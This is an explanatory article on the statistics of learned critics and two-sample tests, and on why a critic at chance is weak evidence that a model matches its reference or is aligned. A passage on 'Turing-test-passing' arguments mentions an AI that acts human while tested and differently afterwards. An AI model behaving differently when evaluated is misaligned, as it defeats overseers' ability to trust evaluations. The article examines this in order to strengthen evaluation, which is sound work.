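# What It Verifies When a Learned Critic Can No Longer Tell Model Outputs from Reference Behaviour

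## Critics, reference behaviour and the inference in question

A learned critic is a machine-learning model that judges the outputs of another model. Developers rely on critics because nobody can read millions of answers or write a formula for a useful literature review or a tactful reply to an angry customer. Developers compare the model's outputs with reference behaviour, such as answers by human experts or by a model they already trust. Sometimes the critic can no longer tell the two apart. Inferring from this that the model behaves as well as the reference requires several assumptions, most of which usually go unstated.

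### Three kinds of critic

A discriminator estimates the probability that an output came from the reference rather than from the model. An everyday example is the software some teachers use to check whether a pupil or a chatbot wrote an essay. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a discriminator to separate the answers of a small language model from those of GPT-5-Chat, a much stronger OpenAI model. They used the discriminator's scores to train the small model to answer more like GPT-5-Chat, a process called distillation.

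A reward model scores how good an output is, regardless of where it came from. Suppose a parcel company is training a chatbot to handle complaints. The reward model might give 2.1 points to a reply with an apology and a tracking link, and −0.4 to a reply that tells the customer to be patient. Training then makes the first kind of reply more common. Developers usually fit the reward model to human preferences before this training starts, then freeze it.

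An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that grades outputs according to written instructions, usually with no extra training for the task. For example, a shop might ask a chatbot which of two draft emails reads better. Chi and colleagues evaluated their small model in a similar way. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, answered each question itself and then scored the small model's answer against its own.

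The categories of AI judge, discriminator and reward model overlap. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, call their critic a judge because it is a language model. But they train it to separate reference answers from generated ones, which makes it a discriminator, and they use its output as a reward. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, used an AI judge as a discriminator, giving an off-the-shelf Llama model two answers to the same prompt and asking which came from the larger "teacher" model and which from its small imitator.

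Critics also differ slightly in how they fail to tell model outputs from reference behaviour. A discriminator gives probabilities near one half. A reward model gives model outputs and reference behaviour the same distribution of scores, and a judge that sees pairs picks the reference about half the time.

### Generative adversarial networks

The idea that a critic's failure to distinguish model outputs from reference behaviour is a sign of success comes in large part from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and which became best known for realistic images. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into, for example, a picture of a face. The discriminator takes either a photograph from the training set or a picture made by the generator, and outputs its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability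 that the picture is a photograph. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police.

Training alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of photographs and a batch of generated pictures. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on the photographs and falls on the generated pictures.
2. Hold the discriminator fixed and generate new pictures. Adjust the generator so that the discriminator's output on them rises. Both networks are differentiable, so calculus gives the direction in which to change each of the generator's parameters.
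3. Go back to the first step.

In a formula, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D: E_ref[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

Here E_ref is the average over reference examples and E_gen is the average over the generator's outputs. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) describes training as continuing until the generator "wins", meaning that the discriminator does no better than random guessing.

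The calculus in step 2 doesn't work for text, because a language model picks words one at a time and one word can't be changed gradually into another. Chi and colleagues therefore treat the discriminator's score as a reward and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) similarly trains a model against a critic, using expert answers to questions, and the critic itself learns to reason.

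Training against a critic can teach a generator more than style. Bou and colleagues gave their critic only reference answers to four-digit multiplications and the generator's current attempts. No program checked the arithmetic during training, yet with a large enough critic the generator became as accurate as one trained against an exact checker. They then trained a generator to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant applications from the title alone. Scientists and AI judges found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those written by leading language models.

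A critic's failure to tell model outputs from reference outputs is more reassuring for multiplication than for grant abstracts. A multiplication has one right answer, so an output that matches a correct reference is itself correct. A grant abstract can look exactly like a real one and still describe an experiment that would never work.

### Advantage and total variation distance

The usual measure of how well a critic tells two sources apart is its advantage, a term from cryptography. The advantage is the share of reference outputs that the critic labels "reference" minus the share of model outputs that it labels the same way. Karpman (2023), in *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography*, defines it this way and ignores the sign, since anyone can reverse the labels of a critic that is reliably wrong.

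With equal numbers of each kind of output, accuracy follows directly. Write a for the first share and b for the second. The critic is right on a fraction a of the reference outputs and on a fraction 1 − b of the model outputs, so

accuracy = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

An advantage of 0.10 therefore means an accuracy of 55%. (Hasan uses the word for the distance between accuracy and one half, which gives half the number.)

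Take a support chatbot whose replies fall into three sorts, with these frequencies:

| Reply | Reference (p) | Model (q) | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Asks for more detail | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Refuses | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

A critic that receives only the type of reply must assign a label to each of the three types, so there are eight possible rules. If it labels refusals "reference" and everything else "model", its advantage is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If it also labels requests for detail "reference", the advantage is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, and no rule does better. Four of the eight rules have zero advantage. Two of these are trivial because they give every reply the same label. A third labels only requests for detail "reference", and it stays at chance even though the model refuses half as often as the reference.

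The ceiling of 0.10 is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences: ½(0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10. The best possible accuracy is one half plus half of this distance, here 55%.

Karpman proves the general case. Let α(x) be the probability that the critic labels output x "reference". Its advantage is the sum, over all possible outputs, of α(x)(p(x) − q(x)). That sum is largest when α(x) is 1 wherever p(x) exceeds q(x) and 0 everywhere else, and its maximum value is the total variation distance. So the best critic assigns each output to its more likely source. Adding randomness does not help because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones, as the lecture-style notes *Total Variation Distance* point out.

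The discussion so far assumes a critic that sees one output at a time. *Sublinear Bounds on the Distinguishing Advantage for Multiple Samples* (Vaudenay, 2020) studies critics that receive several independent outputs from the same source. With n outputs, the upper bound on the critic's advantage can increase to at most n times the bound for a single output. Someone who read a hundred replies from the chatbot above would notice the missing refusals much more than 55% of the time.

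Real critics often fall short of the ceiling. Karpman warns that the best critic needs complete knowledge of both distributions, and that its running time may grow exponentially with the size of the outputs. Hasan trained two small classifiers, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, to separate the answers of a Llama model from those of the larger Llama model it had learned to imitate. RoBERTa's accuracy was 49.9%, which is at chance and would alone have given no sign of a difference. DistilBERT reached 54.5% on the same answers, an advantage of about 0.09. Since no critic's advantage can exceed the total variation distance, that distance must be at least about 0.09, sampling error aside.

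### The 2014 argument

A GAN discriminator outputs a probability instead of a label, and the best possible one has a simple form. Let p(x) be the probability of output x under the reference and q(x) its probability under the generator. At a single x, the discriminator's part of the objective is p(x) log D + q(x) log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives p(x)/D = q(x)/(1 − D), and hence

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

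This is the probability that x came from the reference when both sources are equally common. For the chatbot, the probability is 0.45 for an answer, 0.50 for a request for detail and 0.67 for a refusal. With a cut-off at one half, the formula becomes Karpman's best critic.

Substituting this discriminator into the GAN objective gives 2·JS(p, q) − log 4, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between distributions that equals zero only when they are identical. Training the generator lowers the objective, which reaches its minimum of −log 4 when q equals p. D(x) is then one half for every output. Conversely, if even the optimal discriminator does no better than chance, the generator has reproduced the reference distribution exactly, including the frequency of each kind of output.

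The mathematics is sound, but as Arora and colleagues point out, it assumes that the discriminator can be practically any function and has a practically unlimited supply of examples. Neither assumption holds in practice. A real discriminator is a network of limited size, and if no network of that size can tell the model's outputs from the reference examples, this guarantees only that the two are close in a weaker measure, which they call the neural net distance.

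Statistical tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution have a similar asymmetry. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, train a classifier on part of the two samples and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, accuracy stays near 50%. Accuracy clearly above 50% is therefore evidence of a difference, but accuracy near 50% is much weaker evidence of sameness. Lopez-Paz and Oquab explain in a footnote that when they say a test "accepts" the hypothesis of equal distributions, they mean only that it fails to reject it.

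### From a critic at chance to an aligned model

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue from indistinguishability to safety in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which considers AI systems that learn to copy human behaviour. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. They conclude that indistinguishability from humans is a safe training target, at least with respect to extinction. They think an advanced imitator is likely to imitate well, and their argument does not rely on any critic's score.

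Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* considers, as one option, rewarding an imitator for outputs that a critic, called a "distinguisher", mistakes for a human's. Some failures are then easy to detect. For example, if people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator cannot, the distinguisher can tell them apart just by checking the solutions. The page also warns that the imitator may still differ from people in important ways that are hard to detect.

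*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI whose outputs are indistinguishable from a person's must be aligned. It assumes a machine copy of a person whose outputs no detector can tell from the original's, even using 10^30 arithmetic operations. It then considers replacing the people who run the world with such copies, one at a time. If the outcome changed at any stage, the rest of the world would have acted as a detector, which contradicts the assumption.

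Commenters critical of the post objected that an AI could act like a human during a test and differently afterwards. A defender replied that such an AI has not passed. The reply is consistent, but it works only because "indistinguishable" here means a property that holds in every circumstance, observed or not. One commenter compared this reasoning to a bank that gives a new teller a trustworthiness test, loses its money to that teller, and then decides that the teller must have failed. A learned critic's accuracy comes from a test like the bank's, run on a limited set of outputs before the answer matters.

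Starting from such a test, the full inference runs:

1. On a sample with equal numbers of reference and model outputs, the critic is at chance: its accuracy is statistically no better than 50%.
2. So the critic has no real advantage, on these outputs or on fresh ones.
3. So no critic of its kind has an advantage, meaning no critic with the same architecture and different parameters.
4. So the two distributions are close, with a total variation distance near zero.
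5. So the model also matches the reference in its rare behaviours and its costly ones.
6. The reference behaviour is good.
7. So the model is aligned: it behaves as the people responsible for it intend.

Each step can fail separately.

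## How small a difference the test could have detected

A critic that scores at chance on one sample of outputs may still be better than chance in the long run. How confidently a developer can rule this out depends largely on the number of outputs in the test. A critic that labels 5 out of 10 correctly could have a long-run accuracy of 70%, while one that labels 50,000 out of 100,000 correctly almost certainly has a long-run accuracy within half a percentage point of 50%.

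Statisticians call this kind of problem two-sample testing, which means judging from the outputs of two sources whether the sources have the same distribution. They also have methods for working out how small a difference a given test could reliably have detected.

### The classifier two-sample test

Suppose a company has 2,000 replies from its support staff and 2,000 from its chatbot. The classifier two-sample test of Lopez-Paz and Oquab then has five steps:

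1. Label every staff reply 0 and every chatbot reply 1.
2. Shuffle the 4,000 replies and split them into a training set and a test set, say 3,000 and 1,000.
3. Train a critic on the training set to estimate the probability that a reply came from the chatbot.
4. Measure the critic's accuracy on the test set, counting an estimate above one half as "chatbot".
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least this high if the two sources had the same distribution. If it is below a chosen significance level α, usually 0.05, reject the hypothesis that they do.

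The test set has to be separate because a flexible critic can memorise its training replies. It could then score close to 100% on them even if the staff and the chatbot wrote exactly the same way.

The p-value calculation assumes that the two distributions are the same. A reply then contains no information about its source, so each of the critic's labels is right with probability one half. The number of correct labels out of n follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. For large n, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√n). With 1,000 test replies, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and the test rejects the assumption when the critic gets 527 or more right. A critic that has learned nothing will reach that number by luck about 5% of the time, causing a false alarm.

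Detecting a large difference doesn't take many outputs. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference. With 216 test examples, a small neural network detected the difference between papers on Bayesian methods and papers on deep learning every time. But a model trained to imitate a reference usually differs from it in subtler ways.

### The power formula

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Let the critic's true accuracy, the share of labels it would get right on an unlimited supply of fresh outputs, be ½ + ε. Its advantage is then 2ε.

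The test rejects when the measured accuracy exceeds ½ + Φ⁻¹(1−α)/(2√n). Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. The measured accuracy varies around ½ + ε with a standard deviation of √(¼ − ε²)/√n. The probability that it ends up above the threshold is therefore approximately

power = Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1−α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

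A critic with a true accuracy of 52% can tell the two sources apart slightly better than chance. With a test set of 1,000 outputs, ε√n is 0.632 and Φ⁻¹(0.95)/2 is 0.822, so the numerator is −0.190. Dividing by 0.4996 gives −0.380, and Φ(−0.380) is 0.35, so the test will fail to detect the critic's ability about two times out of three.

The same calculation for other cases, with α at 0.05, gives:

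| True accuracy | Advantage | Power with 200 outputs | Power with 1,000 | Power with 10,000 | Outputs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 9% | 16% | 64% | 15,500 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 14% | 35% | 99% | 3,900 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 41% | 94% | over 99.9% | 620 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 150 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed. These are test outputs only; the critic also needs outputs to train on.

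An accuracy of 52% may sound too small to worry about. But suppose a chatbot matches the reference except that it replaces one reply in 25 with something the reference never contains, such as an insult. The total variation distance is then 0.04, so even the best possible critic is right only 52% of the time. (Rarer harmful outputs need far larger samples.)

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether two road trials of a self-driving car covered the same mix of traffic situations. In a simulation, Lu, Wang and colleagues drew 20,000 points from one distribution and 20,000 from a copy in which a narrow cluster of new points made up a tenth of the total. No critic can exceed 55% accuracy on such data, and theirs reached 53.1%. For their main experiments, with about 20,000 test points, they treat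 51% as the smallest accuracy they can distinguish from chance. This roughly matches the power formula, by which a test of that size would detect a 51% critic about 88% of the time.

### Turning a null result into a bound

Failing to reject does not show that the two distributions are the same. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give the standard reason, which is that the test may have lacked power. With 50 test outputs, a critic with a true accuracy of 55% fails to reach significance more than four times out of five. A developer who wants a reassuring result can therefore make one more likely by testing fewer outputs.

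Liu and Gandy also point to the opposite problem. No model matches its reference exactly, so with enough data the test will reject every model, even those whose differences don't matter. Whether a result is "significant" therefore depends as much on the sample size as on the model.

A confidence bound is more informative. If the critic's measured accuracy is â, a one-sided 95% upper limit for its true accuracy is approximately

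â + 1.645·√(â(1 − â)/n)

For a measured accuracy of 50.0% on 1,000 outputs, the limit is 52.6%, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.052. On 10,000 outputs it would be 50.8%. Lu and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no normal approximation. For the same 1,000 outputs, it gives a more conservative limit of 53.9%.

"The critic was at chance on 1,000 outputs" is better reported as "this critic's true accuracy is probably no higher than 52.6%". This claim is weaker than "the outputs are indistinguishable", but the data support it.

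The bound applies only to that critic. In Hasan's experiment, RoBERTa performed at chance on answers that DistilBERT could partly tell apart. Testing RoBERTa on more answers would have measured its accuracy more precisely, but would not have bounded DistilBERT's accuracy, however many answers were used. No critic's advantage can put an upper limit on the total variation distance either.

Retraining the same critic can change the result, which depends on the random starting values and on which outputs are in the training set. Lu and colleagues split the variance of the measured accuracy into a part from the finite test set, which is at most 1/(4n), and a part from differences between training runs, which a larger test set does not reduce. They therefore train the critic several times and report the spread as well as the mean, since a single run at 50% might only mean that training went badly.

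### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as some margin, rather than from the hypothesis that there is no difference. Researchers can conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin only if the data contradict that starting hypothesis. Drug researchers were early users of such tests, which helped them show that a cheaper new drug worked about as well as an expensive existing one.

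Suppose a chatbot's developer sets the margin at an accuracy of 52%. The developer may then claim equivalence, for this critic, only if the upper confidence limit is below 52%. With 1,000 outputs, that requires a measured accuracy of 49.4% or less, so a result of 50.0% would pass the ordinary test but fail this one. Even if the critic had no ability at all, the developer would have only about a 35% chance of passing with 1,000 outputs. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,900 outputs.

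To also rule out a critic that is reliably wrong, the developer can run two one-sided tests, one to show that its accuracy is below 52% and one to show that it is above 48%. The developer claims equivalence only if both succeed. This takes about 5,350 outputs for the same 80% chance of success.

Choosing the margin is harder than running the test. Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest margin at which the test would succeed, say, 80% of the time if the distributions were identical. For a critic's accuracy on 1,000 outputs, this gives a margin of about 53.9%. The method is convenient, but it makes the difference that counts as negligible depend on the sample size, so a developer with few outputs gets a generous margin. Where the differences could hurt someone, it makes more sense to decide first how much difference is tolerable and then collect enough outputs to test for it. Liu and Gandy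 note that regulations sometimes set the margin in clinical trials.

Their own tests don't use a trained critic. In the two-sample version, the developer chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar two outputs are, and the test compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between them. This gives a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. Because the formula is fixed in advance, the test can put an upper limit on this distance. But a small distance under one kernel may not mean much for the behaviour that people care about.

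An equivalence test can wrongly declare two distributions equivalent when they differ by the margin or more, so the rate of this error matters. Liu and Gandy compared images of the handwritten digit 1 with a mixture of 1s and 3s. A version of the test based on a normal approximation made the error too often, but a version based on resampling the data kept it under control, though with less power.

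### Tests with a stated tolerance

The null hypothesis of a tolerance test is that the difference is within a stated limit, and it is rejected only if the data show otherwise. A trivial difference is then no longer grounds for rejection, but the burden of proof still falls on whoever suspects a larger one.

| Test | Starting hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The distributions are identical | They differ |
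| Tolerance | They differ by less than δ | They differ by δ or more |
| Equivalence | They differ by θ or more | They differ by less than θ |

Only the equivalence test can produce positive evidence that two distributions are close.

Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, build a tolerance test around a learned critic, which they call a distinguisher. They use it to check models that give probabilities, such as "90% likely to be a 7" for a picture of a digit. For each real picture, they draw an artificial label at random using the model's probabilities. They train the distinguisher on some of the data to separate real labels from artificial ones. In the remaining data, they pair real examples with artificial ones and count how often the distinguisher gives the artificial one the higher score. A distinguisher that has learned nothing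 is right in half the pairs.

The AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly. Chen and Lei define the separation between two distributions as the AUC of the best possible distinguisher minus one half. This separation is at least half the total variation distance and at most the full distance. Their test rejects when the measured AUC exceeds ½ + δ by more than chance would explain.

With large enough samples, even a poor distinguisher keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. If the true separation is below δ, even the best possible distinguisher has a true AUC below ½ + δ, and a worse one has a lower AUC. In simulations with identical distributions and α set to 0.05, Chen and Lei found false-alarm rates between 3.6% and 5.4%.

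A poor distinguisher reduces the test's power. If the true separation is 0.10 and the tolerance is 0.05, but the distinguisher's true AUC is only 0.53, the test will almost never reject, even with a million outputs, because 0.53 is below the threshold of 0.55. Chen and Lei prove that the shortfall in AUC is at most twice the distinguisher's average error in estimating how much more likely each example is under one source than under the other.

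This asymmetry makes a learned critic much better at proving a difference than at proving its absence. The critic's quality hardly matters when a tolerance test rejects, since even a crude critic can find a real difference, but it matters a great deal when the test doesn't reject, since a weak critic could have missed one. Using the same critic in an equivalence test doesn't help, because a weak critic makes that test easier to pass.

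Chen and Lei also report the smallest tolerance at which their test does not reject, for two models that recognised handwritten digits with the same 95% accuracy. This tolerance was 0.12 for a random forest and 0.014 for XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. They conclude that XGBoost matches the data better. However, the tolerance is a lower limit on the separation, so a small value can come from either a good model or a weak distinguisher. The distinguisher here was itself an XGBoost model, and it may have been poorly suited to finding another XGBoost model's errors.

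### Training the critic and testing it

A developer with a fixed number of outputs has to divide them between training the critic and testing it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible critic can find complicated patterns that a simple one misses, but it needs more training examples, which leaves fewer for testing.

For example, the developer might have 2,000 outputs. Training on 1,000 of them might produce a critic with a true accuracy of 53%, and testing it on the other 1,000 would then give a power (the chance of a significant result) of 60%. Training on 1,800 might raise the true accuracy to 55%, but it would leave only 200 outputs for testing, and the power would fall to 41%.

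Cross-fitting avoids much of this waste. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a critic on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this with each of the other parts held out. Every output is used for testing once, and each critic still trains on 80% of the data. In simulations by Chen and Lei, cross-fitting had more power than a single split at every sample size they tried. However, the critic must be stable, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes it. Otherwise the usual calculation of the false-alarm rate may be invalid.

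A weak critic can miss a difference completely. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models in Science*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) fitted a single bell curve to data drawn from a mixture of several. They calculated that the best possible critic would be right 65% of the time. Neural networks with either too few training samples or too few hidden units scored about 50%, which would suggest a perfect model. Bischoff and colleagues warn that developers can get a good score for their model just by putting too little work into the critic.

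The power formula would not have revealed this problem, because it takes the critic's true accuracy as an input, and these networks' true accuracy was at chance. They had failed to learn the difference, so a larger test set would only have confirmed that they were at chance. Subtler differences take more training to learn, and *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives a minimum training sample size that grows as the two distributions get closer.

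A developer can check for this problem with a positive control, a known difference planted in the data. For example, the developer could replace 5% of the chatbot's replies with replies from an older version and retrain the critic in the same way. If the critic still scores 50%, its earlier score of 50% is weak evidence that differences of that kind were absent.

### Outputs with many dimensions

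The dimension of an output is the number of values that describe it, so a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has dimension 784. The power formula has no term for dimension, but dimension affects ε because it affects how well the critic can learn.

More dimensions can make a difference easier for a critic to detect. Bischoff and colleagues compared two normal distributions whose means differed by a quarter of a standard deviation in every dimension. The best possible accuracy is 55% with one dimension, 65% with ten, and 89% with a hundred, because the small differences add up. So a critic can easily detect a model that looks right on each measure taken separately.

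A difference is harder to detect when it is confined to a few dimensions. If only one dimension differs, by one standard deviation, the best possible accuracy is 69% however many irrelevant dimensions there are. But the critic has to find the one that matters, and with few training examples some of the irrelevant ones will seem informative by chance. With 10,000 samples, the critic used by Bischoff and colleagues still detected such a difference among as many as 1,000 dimensions. Detection is harder with smaller samples. In Chen and Lei's simulations with 1,000 examples and 200 features, of which only 5 affected the labels, a critic designed to ignore most features had clearly more power than two general-purpose ones. Knowing roughly which dimensions might differ can greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

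Lopez-Paz and Oquab say that their power result is of the best possible order when the dimension is fixed and the sample grows. They leave open the case where the dimension also grows.

Text is an extreme case. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) describes language models that draw each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. A reply of 100 tokens then has about 10^470 possible versions. A test that works for every pair of distributions would need far more samples than anyone could collect. A learned critic avoids this requirement by searching only for patterns it can learn, and it gives no guarantee about other differences.

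Canonne and colleagues get around it by using more information. Their tool, Anubis, tests whether a set of code samples came mostly from a particular language model, using the probability the model assigns to each one. It groups samples of similar probability, then checks how many fall into each group and how they are distributed within it. The developer sets two thresholds, such as "at least 85% of these samples came from the model" and "at most 15% did", and Anubis decides between them. With about 2,000 samples, it was consistently accurate when the thresholds were at least 70 percentage points apart, which is a coarse distinction. A developer usually has the probabilities Anubis needs for the model under test, but nobody has them for human writers.

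### Ignoring differences of wording

A test can also be too sensitive. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and a version that began with "R.A. Fisher". The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to the first and 94.8% to the second. With 168,700 answers to each question, the difference was highly statistically significant, although most people would consider the two questions the same.

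A gap of this size is a total variation distance of 0.078, enough for a critic to reach 53.9% accuracy. If two versions of one question can produce this gap within a single model, the same accuracy in telling a model from its reference is hard to interpret, because it might reflect a change in behaviour or just a change in punctuation.

Acharyya and colleagues replace the single comparison with a set of acceptable variations. The user lists rewordings of the original question that should make no difference, and the test estimates the rate of "yes" answers for each. For a new question, the test finds the rewording with the closest rate and reports a difference only if the gap between the two is too large. With a fixed number of answers per rewording, adding rewordings lowers the test's power, because one of the estimates may land close to the new question's rate by chance. Their analysis covers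 only yes-or-no answers.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares longer answers by meaning, because different words can give the same advice, as in "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". The method converts each answer into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then measures how similar the answers are to each other. If answers from two sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do, the sources probably differ. To get a p-value, the method shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and counts how often the difference after shuffling is at least as large as the real one.

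Rauba and colleagues used this test to compare several language models with GPT-4. Only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 gave significantly different answers, and the researchers describe most of the others as aligned with GPT-4. They add that this holds for the number of answers they sampled, and it may well be due to low power. In another experiment, they asked GPT-4 a medical question, then asked it again with an instruction to act as a "robot from the future". The test found no significant change. We can't tell from the p-value whether GPT-4 gave the same advice both times or the test missed a change.

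Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that when the test does not reject the null hypothesis, one can conclude only that it detected no shift under the chosen measure of similarity. If that measure scores "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" as nearly the same, the test will miss a difference that could kill a patient.

A narrower approach is to test one chosen behaviour. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) monitor how toxic a model's outputs are, or how well it translates, and let the user set how much change to tolerate. Their sequential test evaluates the evidence as outputs arrive and can stop as soon as there is enough, without raising the false-alarm rate. It detected changes using hundreds of prompts. Such a test ignores changes in wording that don't affect the chosen behaviour, but it doesn't measure any other behaviour.

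## Why a critic falls to chance

A large enough test set can show that a critic is at chance, but not why. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, review how physicists check models that imitate computationally intensive simulations. They point out that an AUC near 0.5 is equally consistent with a model that reproduces the data faithfully and a classifier that failed to learn the differences.

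A critic can score close to chance even when the two samples still differ. Gavranović and Kerševan (2023), in *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables*, trained a model to generate particle collisions. They write that if a classifier can't distinguish generated collisions from simulated ones, one can conclude that the two samples are equivalent. Their own classifier scored just above chance, and they traced the remaining difference to rare events. After they selected collisions as physicists do when searching for a new particle, the generated and simulated distributions still differed by up to 10% in places.

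There are at least five possible explanations for a critic at chance:

1. The model's outputs and the reference have the same distribution.
2. The critic class is too weak, so no setting of its parameters captures the difference.
3. A suitable setting exists, but training did not find it, because of poor optimisation or too few examples.
4. The critic's parameters suit earlier versions of the model, and the current version differs from the reference in other ways.
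5. The critic's input leaves out the difference.

A critic's fall to chance is good news only if the model's outputs really match the reference behaviour, and no single observation can confirm that they do. A developer has to rule out the other explanations, and can do so only for differences between the outputs and the reference that are above a certain size.

### Size, optimisation and data

If a critic's accuracy stays near 50% even on its own training examples, then either it is too small to memorise them or its training went badly, unless the developer deliberately prevented memorisation. High accuracy on those examples is less informative, because the critic may only have memorised them. The developer can test for bad training by retraining the same critic from different random starting weights or with another learning rate. If those changes don't help but a larger critic does better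 on fresh outputs, the original was probably too small.

When a critic's accuracy is high on the training examples but 50% on the test set, probably either it had too few examples or the model's outputs really match the reference behaviour. Training the critic on more examples can distinguish the two, because its test accuracy should rise if it lacked data. In one comparison by Bischoff and colleagues, the critic scored about 50% with 50 samples from each source but clearly detected a difference with 1,000. If test accuracy stays at 50% as the data grow, a match becomes more plausible, but a critic that is too weak would also stay at 50%.

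Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, measured how much the critic's size matters. They trained a GAN on small photographs and compared it with a trivial model that only repeats n of the training photographs. For each scoring method, they looked for the smallest n at which the trivial model beat the GAN. A good score should require a large n, because a model that repeats only a few photographs lacks almost all of the reference's variety.

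| Score | Photographs needed to beat the GAN |
|---|---|
| Inception Score | 32 |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | 1,024 |
| Small critic | 32,768 |
| Full-size critic | over 1 million |

The small critic had a quarter as many channels per layer as the full-size one, and this alone made it much less sensitive to lost variety. The Inception Score and FID compare statistics of features from a fixed network, already trained to recognise objects, instead of training a critic.

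### Critics that trained alongside the model

In a GAN, the discriminator's accuracy depends partly on the training schedule. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, observe that as generated examples approach real ones, the gradients that update the discriminator shrink, so it needs more steps to separate them as well as before. The usual schedule, however, gives it a fixed number of steps for each generator update. They prove that a linear discriminator cannot stay optimal under such a schedule with equal learning rates. The discriminator's accuracy can therefore drift towards chance while generated and real examples still differ.

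A developer can check for this by freezing the generator and continuing to train the discriminator. Thanh-Tung and colleagues cite an experiment by Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou in which ordinary training easily produced a perfect discriminator, even for a generator whose samples looked realistic.

A discriminator can also lose abilities it once had. Neural networks often get worse at an old task when they train on a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, showed this with data in eight clusters around a circle. The generator put all its points in one place, and the discriminator learned to give low scores there and higher scores elsewhere. The generator then moved its points, and the discriminator's scores changed to match. By step 3,500 the discriminator classified the generated points from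 step 3,000 as real. The generator went round the circle indefinitely without ever covering all eight clusters.

This happens because the critic trains only on the generator's current outputs. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) notes that storing all the earlier outputs can take too much memory. Some language model developers do keep a sample of them to train the critic on.

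Saved outputs also help explain why a discriminator is at chance. Suppose it can separate last week's chatbot outputs from the reference but not today's. If a new discriminator with the same architecture can separate today's outputs from the reference, the old one failed because its parameters were out of date, not because it was too small.

Even a discriminator that fell to chance because the model's outputs matched the reference behaviour may be useless afterwards. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) points out that the best discriminator for a perfect generator outputs one half for every input, so it doesn't need to retain any useful features. If the developer later changes the model and the old discriminator still scores 50%, that is little evidence that the change was harmless.

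A better test trains a fresh critic from scratch on the frozen model's outputs. It also needs fresh reference data, as Gulrajani and colleagues show with a "model" that repeats its training photographs. Their critic's score, which is lower for a better match, was 0.0002 when they compared this model with the same photographs and 14.7 with new ones. A real GAN scored about 12.9 in both comparisons.

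### Checkerboards in bedrooms and faces

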